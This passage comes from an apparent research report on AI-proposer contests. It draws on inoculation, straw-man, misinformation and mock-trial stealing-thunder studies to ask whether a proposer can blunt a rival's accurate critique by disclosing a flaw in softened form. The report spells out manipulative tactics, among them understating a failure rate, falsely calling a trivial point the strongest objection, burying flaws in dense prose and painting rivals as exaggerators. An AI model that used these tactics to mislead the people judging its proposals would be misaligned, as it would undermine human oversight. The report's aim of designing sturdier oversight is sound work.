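The protection was about equally strong whether the attack came immediately or some days later, but it weakened after two weeks. A judge who reads A's plan and B's critique on the same afternoon is well within that period. But if humans revise the plan during the project, an admission in the original proposal would probably give little protection against a critique that arrives three months into the work.

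### Whether the order matters

These comparisons don't show whether inoculated people are making a mistake, because those people have read a refutation that the untreated group never saw. A good refutation should make the attack less convincing whether people read it before or after the attack. The inoculation effect that should worry a designer of AI contests is any further discounting of the attack that happens because people saw the weak version first. To detect it, an experiment has to test the same refutation both before and after the attack.

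McGuire's second 1961 study, *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, involved 168 students at the University of Illinois who thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic ability for government jobs. In one sitting, they read 600-word passages that attacked or defended four health truisms, with five minutes to read each passage and underline its crucial clauses. The defence came before the attack in some cases and after it in others.

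Average belief was 12.44 on the 15-point scale with neither attack nor defence, and 9.94 with the attack alone. When students read a refutation of the attack's arguments before the attack, belief ended at 12.16, so the attack did almost no harm. When they read the refutation after the attack, belief ended at 12.31. Across all the types of defence, whether the defence came before or after the attack made a negligible difference.

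On this evidence, A would gain nothing by addressing B's criticism in advance if the rules let it reply afterwards. Waiting to reply also lets A avoid mentioning the flaw unless B finds it. The experiment was small, with between 24 and 96 ratings per average, and McGuire suspected that fitting everything into two hours might have hidden effects of order. Still, a judge comparing plans may well read the plan, the critique and the reply in one sitting, much as his students did. The case for addressing the criticism in advance is stronger if the rules don't let A reply, or if the judge stops reading before the reply.

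In the same study, a refutation alone was useless against an immediate attack that used new arguments. Belief ended at 9.96, practically the same as with no defence. Two earlier experiments had found good protection against new arguments, but they left two days or a week between the defence and the attack. McGuire guessed that a refutation makes people look for further support for their belief, and that this takes time. When he gave participants supportive arguments along with the refutation, belief ended at about 11.25 after the same kind of attack.

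That last condition is probably the closest to A's position. A plan consists mostly of reasons to approve it, and a flaw presented with its fix appears among those reasons much as the refutation appeared among McGuire's supportive arguments. If the comparison holds, A would immediately have some protection against criticisms it never mentioned.

None of these experiments tested whether the attack deserved to succeed. McGuire told his students afterwards that he had written the messages as propaganda, without regard to the evidence, and Fransen and colleagues told theirs much the same. One of McGuire's four truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year to check for tuberculosis. Health authorities have since dropped routine X-rays of healthy people, so in that case his refutations helped students keep a belief that did not last. Experiments would have to include true claims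 to show whether people resist those too.

### A judge who starts undecided

All of McGuire's students, and all 679 people in the replication, began with a belief they had held for years, whereas a judge may have only a slight preference for A's plan. McGuire doubted that his results would extend to controversial beliefs. He thought that people who know others disagree with them already have a reason to collect supporting arguments, and might avoid a refutational message because it reminds them how strong the other side is. He predicted that supportive messages would do better on such topics than they had with truisms.

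Later researchers studied controversial topics anyway, including in many of the studies that Banas and Rains combined. Some studies also test *therapeutic* inoculation, which is a message for people who already hold the view that the researchers want to prevent. The name stretches the medical analogy, since doctors normally vaccinate people who are still healthy.

Compton and colleagues describe the best-known example, an experiment on climate change by Sander van der Linden and others with 2,167 participants. The attack was a real petition on which more than 31,000 supposed scientists declare that there is no evidence for human-caused global warming. On its own, the petition lowered people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.48 standard deviations. One group first read that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, and that politically motivated groups use misleading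 tactics to deny this agreement. Another group read the same message plus a refutation of the petition, which explained that some signatures were fake, including those of Spice Girls, and that 31,000 people are only 0.3% of American science graduates. Both messages protected people's estimates, with effects of 0.33 for the short one and 0.75 for the detailed one.

Two later replications confirmed the effect but found it somewhat smaller. In one, the attack came a week after the message. By then the plain statement that 97% of scientists agree had lost about half its effect, while the inoculation's effect had not declined significantly.

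Participants in these experiments didn't need a settled opinion beforehand, because the message gave them one. They learned the 97% figure, then why someone might dispute it, and then encountered the challenge itself. A judge who reads A's plan from the beginning similarly sees the case for the new control system first, then the remark about restarts, and finally B's logs. So a judge's lack of a prior opinion may be less of an obstacle to A than the original theory implies.

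But unlike A's remark, the climate messages told readers that the people behind the attack were trying to mislead them. The climate results would apply more directly if A wrote that competitors "tend to exaggerate" reliability problems. That would attack B as well as soften the disclosure, and a moderator would find it much easier to spot.

A judge who has to defend the plan in front of colleagues may also become harder to persuade with later criticism. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, tried to inoculate people on a disputed question by exposing them to an earlier attack in a group discussion. They thought that defending the position was essential to the effect, and their results favoured that hypothesis. In Banas and Rains's larger collection of studies, though, people who only read a refutation gained as much resistance as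 those who had to produce their own. It would be sensible for a panel choosing between plans to see B's critique before any member has to argue for A.

### Refuting an argument and understating it

These experiments differ most from the water plant case in how the early argument is weakened. McGuire's students read that annual check-ups might swamp the medical system, and then read in detail why they would not, which gave them an answer to the argument. A's line about restarts offers a fix and makes the flaw sound small, but it doesn't rebut the claim that the controller fails in 3 of 10 power cuts.

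A proper test would have three groups read different versions of the plan: one with the understated flaw and no rebuttal, one that adds a rebuttal, and one that doesn't mention the flaw. All three groups would then read the same accurate critique. None of the experiments described so far did this. In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis found that messages presenting both sides of an issue protected better against later propaganda than one-sided messages, but McGuire remarks that their result left it unclear how much of the protection came from the refutation. He went on to ask whether supportive arguments add anything to a refutation, but he didn't test mentioning an opposing argument without refuting it.

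Research on the *straw man*, a distortion of an opponent's argument that makes it easier to attack, is somewhat relevant here because the distorted argument is weak even though no one has refuted it. George Bizer, Shirel Kozak and Leigh Ann Holterman ran one of the first experiments on its effects in 2009. According to *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026), they asked people to choose between two fictitious candidates for office and varied whether one of them used a straw man. Some participants believed the election was in their own state, and others believed it was in a distant one. The straw man made no difference over the whole sample. It helped the candidate who used it when the election was distant, but had no effect when it was in the participants' own state. It also worked better on people who like to settle on an opinion quickly.

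Distortion therefore seems to work on people who aren't reading closely. An official responsible for one water plant should be fairly safe, but one who approves forty routine plans a day is in much the same position as a voter judging an election in another state. This is in some tension with Banas and Rains's finding that involvement makes no difference to inoculation. Refutation may work however closely people read, while understatement works only if they read carelessly.

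Younis's own experiments suggest that misrepresenting an opponent's case lowers readers' opinion of the speaker. Participants read six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then argued for the other, after restating A's case accurately, misrepresenting it or not restating it at all. In a pilot test, readers rated the accurate versions 4.88 out of 7 for accuracy and the distorted ones 2.54, so they could tell the two apart. Two hundred people then rated how trustworthy Speaker B was, and another two hundred rated how reasonable the reply was. Compared with no restatement, misrepresentation lowered trust by 0.35 points on a 7-point scale and reasonableness by 0.67. An accurate restatement did not improve either rating.

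Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), in *What makes a straw man acceptable*, found that readers tolerate a straw man better when it distorts an argument than when it distorts the opponent's overall position. Younis describes another of their experiments, in which a straw man became less acceptable when the French word *puisque* ("since") introduced it, possibly because the word drew attention to the claim that the opponent had really said this. Across their studies, people agreed less with speakers who used a straw man than with speakers who argued fairly.

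These results are hard to apply here mainly because the order is reversed. Younis's participants had just read the original statement, so they could check the restatement against it. A judge who reads A's remark about restarts has nothing to compare it with until B produces the logs. The comparison is then easy, and if the judge makes it, A should lose trust as the misrepresenting speakers did. B can help by quoting A's sentence next to the test results. In the straw-man studies, nobody restated the original argument in full after it was distorted, so the studies don't show whether the distortion would have weakened it.

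### Certainty after resisting

A softened disclosure might also work by making the judge more certain. The judge reads about the restarts, decides they aren't a reason to reject the plan, and becomes more confident in the plan after weighing an objection to it. B would then find it harder to change the judge's mind.

Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty (2002) studied this kind of confidence in *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* by having people argue against a message that challenged their views. Those who noticed that they had resisted became more certain of their original attitude if they thought the message was strong, but their certainty didn't change if they thought it was weak. In one experiment the researchers only told participants that the arguments were compelling or specious, and in another they varied the actual quality of the arguments.

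If A's admission sounds trivial, the judge learns nothing by dismissing it, so it cannot produce inoculation in this way. It could do so if A presented the trivial point as a serious one, for example by writing that "the strongest objection to this design is the occasional need for a manual restart". The judge would then feel that the plan had withstood the strongest objection to it. Because people's beliefs about the strength of the message were enough to produce the effect, this wording may be more dangerous than a passing mention. However, a moderator with access to B's logs could use them to show that A's claim to have stated the strongest objection is false.

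Two follow-up papers found further limits on the effect. *Source Credibility and Attitude Certainty* found that resisting a message raised certainty only when the message came from a source with high expertise. An AI proposer that knows more about control systems than the judge would often meet that condition. *Resistance to Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* found that certainty rose mainly in people who were thinking carefully. This is the opposite of the straw-man result, in which careful readers were the ones unaffected. A proposer trying to exploit both effects would have to write differently for different judges, hiding the flaw in a vague phrase for a hurried official and telling a conscientious one that it is the main objection.

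A judge who is more certain may still not be more resistant to later arguments. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) argues that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has, rather than simply making the attitude harder to change. After dismissing an objection, a judge who mostly likes A's plan might hold on to it more firmly, but a judge who sees good arguments on both sides might only become surer that the question is close. B's logs could then settle it.

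## Experiments on telling accurate criticism from false

The classic resistance experiments can't show how easily a judge might resist an accurate critique such as B's test logs, because the researchers wrote the attacks without regard to whether they were true. Studies of inoculation against misinformation often ask participants to judge true statements as well as false ones.

Inoculation experiments haven't always tested whether people can tell true information from false. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies. Of these, 31 measured how credible people found misinformation, 26 measured how credible they found real information, and only 12 measured how well they told the two apart. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a later review of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, has two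 main outcomes, both of which concern only misleading content. Without true statements in the test, researchers can't tell whether a participant has become more perceptive or now disbelieves everything.

### Discernment and response bias

Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* explains that psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of judgment that grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator has to decide whether a blip is a plane or static. He can catch more planes by getting better at reading the screen, or by calling more blips planes, which also produces more false alarms.

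A judge deciding whether to accept a criticism is in the same position. Accepting an accurate criticism is a *hit* and rejecting it is a *miss*. Accepting a false criticism is a *false alarm* and rejecting it is a *correct rejection*. (Stafford uses the opposite labels, so calling a fake story fake is a hit. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* uses the same labels as this report.) In a hypothetical example, a judge sees 100 accurate criticisms and 100 false ones, before and after one of two treatments.

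| | Hits | False alarms | Discernment (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 80 | 40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Treatment X | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Treatment Y | 60 | 20 | 1.09 | +0.29 |

The last two columns come from the formulas

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)],

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. *Discernment* is the ability to tell accurate criticisms from false ones. *Response bias* is the general tendency to accept or reject, and a positive *c* means that the judge leans towards rejecting.

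Both treatments halve the number of false criticisms that the judge accepts, so they would look equally good in a study that tested only false criticisms. But treatment Y does this by making the judge more skeptical of all criticism, so the judge also rejects 40 accurate criticisms instead of 20. Treatment X also shifts *c*, the measure of bias, because the judge accepts fewer criticisms overall. A shift in bias therefore doesn't by itself prove that people have started doubting true claims.

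Whether treatment Y helps or harms the judge depends on how many of the criticisms are accurate. If only 20 in 100 are accurate, the treatment reduces the judge's errors from 36 to 24. If 80 in 100 are, it increases them from 24 to 36. More doubt might therefore help someone scrolling past dubious headlines, but it probably would not help a judge whose proposers have to back their criticisms with test logs.

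### The dispute over Bad News

Much of the argument about whether inoculation works like treatment X or treatment Y concerns *Bad News*, a browser game in which players run a fictitious fake-news operation and learn its techniques. Researchers reported that in early experiments players spotted more misinformation after playing. According to Stafford, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed the data in 2023 and concluded that players had become more sceptical of news in general, but no better at telling true news from false.

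*Re-examining the bad news game* summarizes the figures. In one experiment with 198 participants, players shifted towards answering "false" by 0.47 standard deviations, while their discernment rose by only 0.09, a gain that could easily be chance. Among more than 14,000 online players, with no control group, bias shifted by 0.40 and discernment rose by 0.17. Two newer experiments are consistent with the reanalysis. *Re-examining the bad news game* found no evidence that the game helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones, and *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* found a shift in bias with little if any change in discernment.

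Supporters of inoculation replied with far more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made participants better at telling reliable information from misinformation, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall.

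Stafford says this result moved him back towards thinking inoculation effective, but his reservation is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of falsehood, adding more of them would not correct it. He also points to an independent study from 2024 in which inoculation made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

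Both sets of results could be right if training helps people with false news that shows the signs they have learned but does little for other false news. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) raises a related doubt, that people who recognise techniques when a researcher asks them to look may not notice them unprompted.

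Even if the critics are right, general scepticism would serve proposer A poorly, because a judge who believes less of everything also believes less of A's plan. A needs the judge to doubt B's critique without doubting A's own claims. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* adds that players may only have changed how they used the rating scale. A judge who marks every statement one point lower would still rank the plans in the same order.

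### What happens to belief in true statements

Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, separated manipulation from falsehood. In five studies with 7,286 online participants, they used headlines based on real examples of true and false news and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people recognise it but did not help them tell truth from falsehood. An accuracy prompt, which draws attention to whether content is true, didn't help on its own either. Combining the two improved discernment by strengthening belief in true headlines.

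Inoculation can leave people more open to accurate claims, at least when it is paired with the right intervention. But the video failed on its own, and that would matter in a contest between proposers. B could write, truthfully, that the backup controller "fails just when families need clean water most". A judge who had learned only to notice emotional wording would notice it here but would know no more about the failure rate.

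In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues had half of 3,007 Americans read a warning about "fake experts", people whom propagandists present as authorities on subjects they know little about. The warning described the tobacco industry's use of this tactic and its current use against climate science and genetically modified food. The other half read about an airline. Everyone then rated the accuracy of eight headlines on a four-point scale. The four accurate headlines cited real experts, and the four false ones cited people such as a farmer or science majors. The paper reports results for each headline separately, so readers can see what happened to individual true claims.

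The warning lowered belief in each of the four false headlines by 0.13 to 0.15 points. Belief in three of the four accurate headlines changed by between −0.01 and +0.02 points. The fourth said that 90 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine considered genetically modified food safe. People who had read the warning rated it 0.05 points less accurate and were less likely to want to click on it. Chun and colleagues suggest that the laureates looked like fake experts. Readers may have applied the lesson correctly, since a prize in physics doesn't make someone an authority on crops, and still ended up doubting a true claim. But the drop is small and only just reached statistical significance, and it was one of eight comparisons (two ratings for each accurate headline), so it could be due to chance.

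Participants also read a longer misleading article on one of the two subjects. It lowered the accuracy of uninoculated people's beliefs by 0.087 points on climate and 0.115 on modified food. For inoculated people, the drops were 0.054 and 0.064. Chun and colleagues found no significant protection, but their margins of error are wide enough to allow anything from no protection to complete protection.

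A newer experiment taught people a much broader set of techniques. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, drew up a list of persuasion strategies from 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. The researchers then assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions:

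- no briefing;
- an accuracy prompt;
- a briefing on the strategies;
- a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false;
- the full briefing, which combined the strategies with the reminder.

Each person rated 7 true and 13 false claims on a seven-point scale.

True claims received an average rating of 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups. The full briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23 points. Discernment, here the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims, grew by the same amount, but the increase was not statistically significant. The gap grew by 0.42 points on claims that participants called unfamiliar and by 0.04 on familiar ones. Guo and colleagues think that people who lack the facts rely more on how a claim is presented. More people dropped out of the strategy briefings than out of the other conditions, so those who finished the briefings may have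 been unusually motivated.

The briefing helped most when people knew little about the topic, as would be true of a judge unfamiliar with backup controllers. But it helps only if false claims are worded differently from true ones. In the playbook experiment, a language model wrote all the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. Two capable proposers might word accurate and inaccurate criticisms equally well, leaving the judge few stylistic clues.

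Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to two older language models, which rated claims while playing the part of American adults. Without the reminder, the strategies made one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, worse at telling true claims from false. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its rating of false claims did not fall, so the gap between the two ratings halved from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96. The other model, GPT-4o-mini, improved with or without the reminder. The human participants who learned the strategies without the reminder showed no loss of belief in true claims.

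### Spotting manipulation or resisting the target

Researchers who think inoculation teaches people to spot manipulation can cite much of this evidence. If the treatments simply made people contrary, belief in true statements should have fallen in the playbook experiment, but it did not. Mikey Biddlestone and colleagues tested three short videos, one each about polarizing language, conspiracy theories and fake experts, on 1,583 people. Each video helped people detect the manipulative content it described without changing how they saw other content, but only the polarization video significantly improved their ability to tell manipulative content from other content.

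A twelve-country experiment was a more demanding test because it included true statements that were unwelcome to the side the inoculation defended. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) recruited 6,816 people and tried six inoculation messages. Each message warned that politically motivated groups were misleading the public about climate change. Participants then read 20 real tweets containing climate disinformation, and later judged 20 statements as true or false. Five of these statements were true but could be used to argue for delaying climate action, such as the statement that switching to electric vehicles can cost billions in infrastructure upgrades.

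One of the six messages told people to ask themselves whether information was accurate. It raised the number of correct answers by about a third of a statement out of 20, mainly because people rejected more of the false arguments for delay. Any change in how often they rejected the true ones was smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. None of the six messages made people noticeably more inclined to call statements false. If inoculation made people reject everything from the opposing side, they should also have rejected more of the true arguments for delay.

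The opposite reading is that inoculation makes people resist whatever it targets. The target was false in nearly all these experiments, so a treatment that only made people resist its target would still appear to improve discernment. When Pennycook and colleagues separated the target from falsehood, the video alone taught people to recognize manipulation but didn't help them judge truth. The headline about the Nobel laureates also fits this reading, since it was true but resembled the target. The older finding that inoculation protects people against arguments it never mentioned suggests that the resistance can spread beyond the target.

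Spampatti and colleagues' result is also weaker evidence against this reading than it first appears. Their inoculations had little effect on false messages, so they were unlikely to suppress true ones. They also report results by type of statement for only one of the six inoculations, which told people to think about accuracy and was the least likely to make anyone take sides.

People seem to resist claims that carry the signs they have learned to distrust. This improves their judgment when the signs usually accompany falsehoods, as they did in most experiments by supporters of inoculation. Resisting such claims would not protect people from a teacher who chose the signs badly or dishonestly. Chun and colleagues recommend that future studies vary a claim's accuracy independently of the expert's legitimacy, which would help settle the matter.

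### When the target is one true claim

The researchers wanted participants to believe true things, and most of their treatments taught general techniques. A proposer would want the judge to discount one specific criticism, and might target it because it is true and damaging. None of these experiments inoculated people against an accurate claim and then measured whether they believed it. The Nobel headline comes closest, but the researchers weren't trying to discredit it.

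Average scores would also hide the effect. Suppose A's softened disclosure makes the judge in the first row of the table reject one accurate criticism they would otherwise have accepted. Hits fall from 80 to 79, and *d′* from 1.09 to 1.06. Almost any experiment would find discernment unchanged, although the rejected criticism might be the one about the backup controller. Reassuring averages for true headlines are therefore weak evidence about a proposer that targets one fact.

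One of Spampatti and colleagues' messages does resemble A's tactic in another respect. It admitted in advance that climate action would need substantial funding and might reduce people's quality of life, but said scientists still judged it less risky than doing nothing. Many of the hostile tweets exaggerated those same drawbacks. The message did not detectably protect people's feelings about climate action over the 20 tweets. After the first tweet alone, people who had read the message felt more positive than the untreated group by about 0.09 standard deviations, a difference that narrowly missed significance. A passing remark about restarts might do even less than a frank paragraph with an explicit warning. But people in the climate experiment read 20 attacks on a subject they had heard about for years, whereas A's judge might read one critique of a machine the judge had never heard of.

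Memory researchers have studied a related harm called the tainted truth effect. After people witness an event and read an accurate account of it, an unfounded warning that the account contains errors may lead them to reject correct details from it. A's remark differs from this warning because it comes before the information and accuses nobody.

Philosophers have debated whether a judge could be right to discount a criticism because a speaker predicted it. In *Evidential Preemption*, Endre Begby describes speakers who make a claim and warn listeners that they will later meet contrary evidence. The warning implies that the evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account. Begby argues that this can inoculate an audience against the evidence and so enable manipulation. A's line about restarts could work similarly by suggesting that the plan already allows for whatever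 B is about to say. *Against Evidential Preemption* (2026) replies that such warnings give listeners no reason to treat the later evidence differently.

The arithmetic of the earlier worked example suggests that A's prediction that B will complain can justify ignoring B's bare assertion, but not discounting authentic logs. If A convinces the judge that B would call the controller unreliable whether or not it was, then B's assertion is equally likely under a good plan and a bad one, and the judge should ignore it. But B could not honestly produce logs showing 3 failures in 10 power cuts if the controller had never failed.

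An experiment could test the case directly by adding false criticism to the comparison of softened, rebutted and absent admissions. Half the judges in each group would read B's genuine figure of 3 failures in 10, and the other half an invented figure of 9 in 10. If the softened admission lowered belief in only the invented figure, it would have improved discernment. If it lowered belief in both equally, it would have made judges more doubtful of B in general, which would be enough to help A. Belief in the genuine figure could also seem likely to drop more, because "occasional" is easier to reconcile with 3 in 10 than with 9 in 10, and a judge might decide that A had already admitted this.

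## Mock-trial experiments on admitting damaging facts first

A trial is structured much like a contest between proposers. Two advocates want opposite verdicts, each gains by exposing weaknesses in the other's case, and in a jury trial laypeople decide. A lawyer who knows something damaging to the client faces the same choice as proposer A, who can raise the flaw or wait to see whether B does. Psychologists have tested this choice on mock jurors since the early 1990s. Their experiments resemble the water plant case more closely than the experiments on truisms or fake news do, because the damaging fact is true within the trial's story and the jurors start without a settled opinion.

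### What lawyers expect jurors to infer

The law professor Kathryn Stanchi, in *Playing with Fire*, reviews a long dispute among lawyers about volunteering bad facts. Many trial lawyers favour it because it makes them look honest and lets them describe the fact first, in their own words. Robert Klonoff and Paul Colby advise against it in almost all cases. Their *sponsorship theory* assumes that jurors expect each lawyer to present the best possible case. If a lawyer volunteers a bad fact, jurors will therefore conclude that it is important and that it couldn't be described more favourably. Suppose an employee who is suing for discrimination lost a previous job. On this theory, the employee's lawyer should let the other side mention it and then argue in closing that it is irrelevant.

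If sponsorship theory is right, a softened disclosure hurts A before B says anything. The judge would treat "an occasional manual restart" as the most flattering description available and assume that the truth is worse. Lawyers who volunteer bad facts expect jurors to conclude instead that a side willing to mention a problem can't be very worried about it. Dziuda's rational decision maker would draw neither conclusion from a small admission, so experiments are needed to find out which one jurors draw.

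An early test by Douglas Rice and Ellen Leggett went against sponsorship theory. In their mock civil case, as Stanchi describes it, a family sued a carmaker after a young man who had been drinking died when his car overturned. Some jurors heard the family's lawyer raise the drinking first and respond that the man was not known as a drinker and that his blood alcohol was within the legal limit. These jurors gave less weight to the carmaker's argument about drinking than jurors who heard nothing about it from the family's lawyer. They also thought the family's lawyer more honest and the carmaker's lawyer less honest. If judges react the same way, A's admission could damage B's reputation as well as B's argument.

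Klonoff and Colby objected that the lawyer who stayed silent in Rice and Leggett's experiment never answered the attack. They advise waiting for the attack and then replying, which the experiment didn't test.

### The first trials

The best-known experiments on stealing thunder are in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993). In the first experiment, 257 college students read or heard an assault trial. (A US government abstract of the paper misprints this as 1,257.) The defendant had earlier convictions for the same crime. In one version nobody mentioned them, in another the prosecutor brought them up, and in the third the defence attorney brought them up and the prosecutor repeated them.

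Jurors were most willing to believe the defendant was guilty when only the prosecutor raised the convictions, less willing when the defence raised them first, and least willing when nobody did. The first two groups learned the same damaging fact, so the experiment comes close to the comparison that defines the failure in the water plant case, between judges who meet the same criticism with and without an earlier admission. But as Stanchi points out, the defence attorney who volunteered the convictions also argued that they were no evidence of guilt, and the trial judge's instructions repeated that argument. Jurors who heard about the convictions only from the prosecutor did not hear the argument from the attorney or the judge.

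The second experiment avoided this problem. Its 148 students heard a civil case about a shipyard worker who had died of lung cancer after exposure to asbestos. The worker's side relied on an expert who had used medical records to trace the cancer to asbestos. In an earlier trial, the same expert had testified that medical records could not establish a cause. Whether he or the other side brought this up, he gave the same reply, that an expert could testify for either side of such a controversial question.

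When the other side raised the earlier testimony, 43% of jurors found for the worker. When the expert raised it himself, 65% did, compared with 58% when nobody mentioned it. If the three groups were the same size, the 22-point gap between the first two figures has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The 7-point gap between admitting the testimony and leaving it unmentioned could easily be chance. The groups didn't differ significantly on whether asbestos had caused the cancer, which was the question the expert had come to answer. Volunteering the testimony therefore seems to have changed jurors' verdicts more than their beliefs about the cause of the cancer, on which the verdicts should have been based.

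This result differs from McGuire's finding that a refutation worked about equally well before and after an attack. One possible reason is that the asbestos lawyers attacked the expert's character. Stanchi describes a study of the 1988 US presidential campaign that compared messages sent before and after attack advertisements. Among voters with weak party loyalty, the early messages worked better against attacks on a candidate's character, but later replies worked better against attacks on a policy. B uses its logs to attack the merits of A's plan, and the judge is only weakly attached to that plan, so on this evidence A should wait until B has attacked before responding.

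Williams and colleagues also ran a path analysis, which estimates how one thing affects another through a third. It suggested that volunteering the damaging fact made the person who disclosed it seem more credible to jurors, and that this changed their verdicts. However, Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, notes that their measure of credibility combined ratings of how trustworthy, how prepared and how convincing the person was. Jurors who have already decided in someone's favour will naturally call that person convincing, so the verdict may have influenced the rating.

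### Admitting a fact without playing it down

The later experiments in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) bear more directly on softening. Mock jurors read the transcript of a vehicular homicide trial. The defendant had been drinking at a party before a head-on collision that killed the other driver. Because the testing equipment was faulty, nobody knew his blood alcohol level.

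The first experiment compared four versions of the trial:

- nobody mentioned the drinking;
- the prosecutor got the defendant to admit it under cross-examination;
- the defendant volunteered it when his own lawyer questioned him, without any explanation;
- the defendant volunteered it but added that he had not drunk enough to be intoxicated and had felt safe to drive.

Jurors gave the highest ratings of guilt when the prosecutor brought up the drinking and the lowest when nobody mentioned it. The plain admission led to significantly fewer findings of guilt than when the prosecutor brought it up. The downplayed admission also led to fewer, but not significantly. Dolnik and colleagues concluded that admitting a damaging fact first works without downplaying it.

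Of the admissions tested in these trials, the downplayed one most resembles A's line about restarts, and it did no better than a frank one. If the same holds for AI proposers, A would gain little by writing "occasional" instead of "3 in 10", which should encourage anyone designing a contest between them. The result is only weak evidence that softening does harm, though, because the gap between the two admissions may be due to chance. Dolnik and colleagues also thought jurors might have found the defendant's excuse self-serving, and a language model with time to compose its plan could probably find a better one.

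Only the downplayed admission made the defendant seem more credible, but the plain one improved his verdict more. This fits poorly with the idea that admissions work through credibility, and that explanation failed when Dolnik and colleagues tested it directly. Kotowski replies that their test could miss the influence of credibility if another factor also affected the verdict.

The plain admission's success is also worrying. The defendant had drunk the same amount whoever mentioned it first, and he told the jurors about it himself in both cases. If the judge of the water plant took a 3 in 10 failure rate less seriously because A had volunteered it, even full disclosure might get an unsafe plan approved.

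### Why jurors react less

Dolnik and colleagues' second experiment tested two explanations. One, which they called "old news is no news", is that jurors pay less attention to a fact the second time they hear it. The other, "change of meaning", is that jurors are puzzled when someone volunteers a fact against his own interest, and resolve the puzzle by deciding the fact isn't very damaging.

To separate these explanations, the researchers added a version in which the defendant admitted the drinking and the prosecutor never mentioned it. The admission reduced findings of guilt about as much as it did when the prosecutor repeated it, so boredom with repetition can't be the main cause. Jurors also rated the evidence as weaker and less damaging when the defendant had volunteered it, which is the reverse of what sponsorship theory predicts. Kipling Williams, who worked on both the 1993 and 2003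 studies, told Purdue News that jurors think the news can't be so bad if the attorney is willing to bring it up. But the researchers couldn't tell when jurors changed their view of the evidence, so some may have reached a verdict first and then played down the evidence to justify it.

One of the four routes suggested for the water plant was that B's critique might seem repetitive. These results make that route look less likely and add a fifth, in which the judge decides the restarts are trivial because A was willing to mention them. The judge would form this opinion before reading B's logs, so B would have to change the judge's mind about how serious the problem is as well as supply the figure.

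In another version, the prosecutor accused the defendant during cross-examination of trying to manipulate the jury by revealing the damaging information first. The admission then no longer significantly reduced findings of guilt compared with the version where the prosecutor had raised the drinking. *Weathering the crisis* reports a similar result for companies that announce their own crises before the media can. The announcement helped only when people were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. People strongly attached to the brand responded more favourably to such announcements.

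The prosecutor's accusation worked even though the defendant had plainly admitted the drinking. A rival could therefore use the same accusation against a proposer that had disclosed everything, and make the judge less willing to credit honest admissions.

### Careful and distracted jurors

The effect may depend on how closely jurors follow the case. Howard and colleagues (2006), in *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, played mock jurors a criminal trial in which the damaging fact was the defendant's record. Some heard a quiet, fast recording with more complex language and had to rate its sound quality as they listened. They believed they were only helping to test the materials. Others heard a clearer recording, and the researchers told them their answers mattered and asked for their full attention.

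Volunteering the record reduced guilty verdicts only among the distracted jurors, who seem to have used the impression of honesty as a shortcut. According to Stanchi, the attentive jurors were if anything more likely to convict when the defence volunteered it. Howard and colleagues suggest that these jurors either felt manipulated or overcorrected for a bias in their own thinking.

This fits the evidence that straw men work on people who aren't reading closely. It also gives a proposer a second way to exploit an admission, since difficult language was one of the things that made jurors vulnerable. Proposer A could put its line about restarts in dense technical prose, and the judge might then rely more on whether A seemed honest. Limiting the length and complexity of plans would make this harder.

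An earlier unpublished experiment by Ondrus and Williams (1995), reported by Kotowski, found the opposite. When a political candidate admitted taking part in a scandal, voters were almost as willing to support the candidate as they would have been without the scandal, but the admission helped more when people were not mentally busy. The two studies used different stories and measures, and nobody seems to have explained the disagreement. Paying attention may therefore not protect a judge from being swayed by an admission.

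### A failure to find the effect

Kotowski suspected that studies differed partly because they used different measures, so he used the same measures in three settings. His 180 students read about a legal case, an applicant for a bank teller job who had once been fired for stealing money, and a dating situation. They rated how persuasive the main character was from 1 to 100. The admission came in four versions, with or without a rebuttal and with or without a sign that someone else could have revealed the information. The last column gives the range of averages across these versions.

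| | Nobody reveals the fact | Someone else reveals it | The person admits it |
|---|---|---|---|
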